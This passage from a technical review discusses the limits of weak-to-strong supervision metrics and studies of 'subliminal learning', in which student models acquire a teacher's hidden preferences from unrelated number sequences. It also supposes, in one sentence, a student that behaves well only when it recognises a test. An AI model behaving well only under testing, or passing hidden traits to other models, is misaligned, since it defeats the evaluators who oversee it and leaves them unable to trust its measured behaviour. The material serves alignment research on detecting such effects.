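Accuracy and PGR count every mistake equally. Suppose a supervisor checks a million computer commands, of which 100 are dangerous, and labels 95 per cent of them correctly but misses 20 of the dangerous ones. A student trained on those labels might label 98 per cent correctly and miss all 100 dangerous commands. If the strong ceiling is 99 per cent, the student's PGR is 0.75, although it is useless for finding dangerous commands, which matters most.

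A system that searches for highly rated plans makes this worse, because it can find the rare cases that the student misjudges. If one plan in 10,000 is harmful but gets a perfect score, a search through 50,000 randomly chosen plans has more than a 99 per cent chance of including at least one such plan. Burns and colleagues leave open whether a reward model with a high PGR would still work once another model is trained to maximise its scores.

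Research on worst-group accuracy is a partial exception, because it measures a model's accuracy on the group where it performs worst. Some of its methods give more weight to small groups, while others minimise the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which ordinary distillation, from a strong teacher to a weaker student, harmed performance on minority groups.

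They also prove that weak-to-strong training can fail when the share of a minority group changes between the teacher's training data and the student's. In one example, the minority makes up 40 per cent of the teacher's data but only 10 per cent of the student's, and the test contains equal numbers from both groups. If the models represent group membership in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of weak labels, then, apart from a common factor,

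teacher's error = p + 0.01g

student's error = 1 + 0.09g

Here p measures how complicated the teacher's representation of the groups is, and g measures how far apart the groups are. If p is 3 and g is 40, the teacher's error is 3.4 and the student's is 4.6. More weak labels would not help, because the last term in the student's error does not depend on their number.

These results concern groups that appear often enough to measure. The data may contain no examples of catastrophic failure, so there may be no group to reweight.

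The older work could also assume that a student behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. A student that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests, and its accuracy on held-out examples would not reveal this.

### Traits that the labels do not mention

Methods for correcting labels assume that a teacher can do harm only through wrong labels. Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise 3s without seeing any, but it was trained on probabilities that explicitly included the class "3". In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they called subliminal learning.

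*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers prompt a teacher model with the statement that it loves owls, then have it continue lists of numbers such as 192, 437, 362. They keep only the outputs that consist entirely of numbers in the right format, and finetune a student on them. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but is not given the prompt about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

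As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise it, Cloud and colleagues' theorem concerns a teacher and student that start from the same weights. Under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher. A simplified version shows why. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in the outputs on the training inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one gradient step of size k to reduce the squared difference,

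change in student's weights = k JᵀJd

and the product of this change with d is k|Jd|², which cannot be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, even if the inputs have nothing to do with owls. This does not guarantee that the student acquires the trait, because most of the step may be in other directions. It also does not directly cover a teacher that got its preference from a prompt, since that teacher's weights are the same as the student's.

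Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activations, and that finetuning on the numbers gives the student a similar vector. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it generated the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student.

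Developers might infer from the theorem that they could avoid the problem by using unrelated models as teacher and student. Tang and colleagues tested this with small open models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control (per cent) | Median rise in the animal's probability among those (percentage points) |
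|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18 | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

In every condition, preferences passed between models far more often than chance would explain, but the effect was usually very small unless the models were the same. Transfer between different models was more consistent in on-policy distillation, where it occurred in 26 of 30 pairs and the smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one tested, up to 2.8 billion parameters. Part of the explanation is that the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, including those for animal names. When Tang and colleagues removed these names from the loss in one small-to-large pair, almost all of the effect disappeared.

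Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a finetuning method that trains a small adapter instead of all the model's weights. They found the strongest effects with adapters of medium rank (a measure of how many directions the adapter can change) and no effect with full finetuning. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 12.9 per cent without a system prompt, compared with 8.9 per cent before finetuning.

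Feng and colleagues traced the peak at medium rank to using one learning rate for every adapter. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the smallest adapters acquired the preference most strongly. With about 26,000 examples from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a fully finetuned student. With 500,000 examples, full finetuning also transferred the preference strongly, so the effect does not require LoRA. Because they chose the learning rates that produced the most transfer, these figures do not measure the effect's usual strength.

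Penalties on large weights also increased the transfer. In the theory of self-distillation, such penalties help a student avoid fitting its teacher's random errors. Here they seem to favour a simple change that fits all the teacher's outputs at once, and that change includes the unwanted preference. A penalty that protects against random errors can therefore increase the transfer of an unwanted preference.

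This matters less for labels written by people than for plans in which models supervise other models. In a chain of increasingly large models, an early supervisor might pass on an unwanted trait through labels that are all correct. The evidence so far mostly concerns simple preferences. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard method, with a prompted teacher, produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models and failed for a more complex bias, the claim that AI is superior to humans. But *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the effect in models that process both images and text, for preferences about faces as well as animals.

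Even a developer who knows the teacher's trait may not know which traits to test the student for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied preferences for cities, animals and colours, and found that students also came to prefer things similar to the teacher's favourite. Their preference for these similar things often grew more than their preference for the favourite itself.
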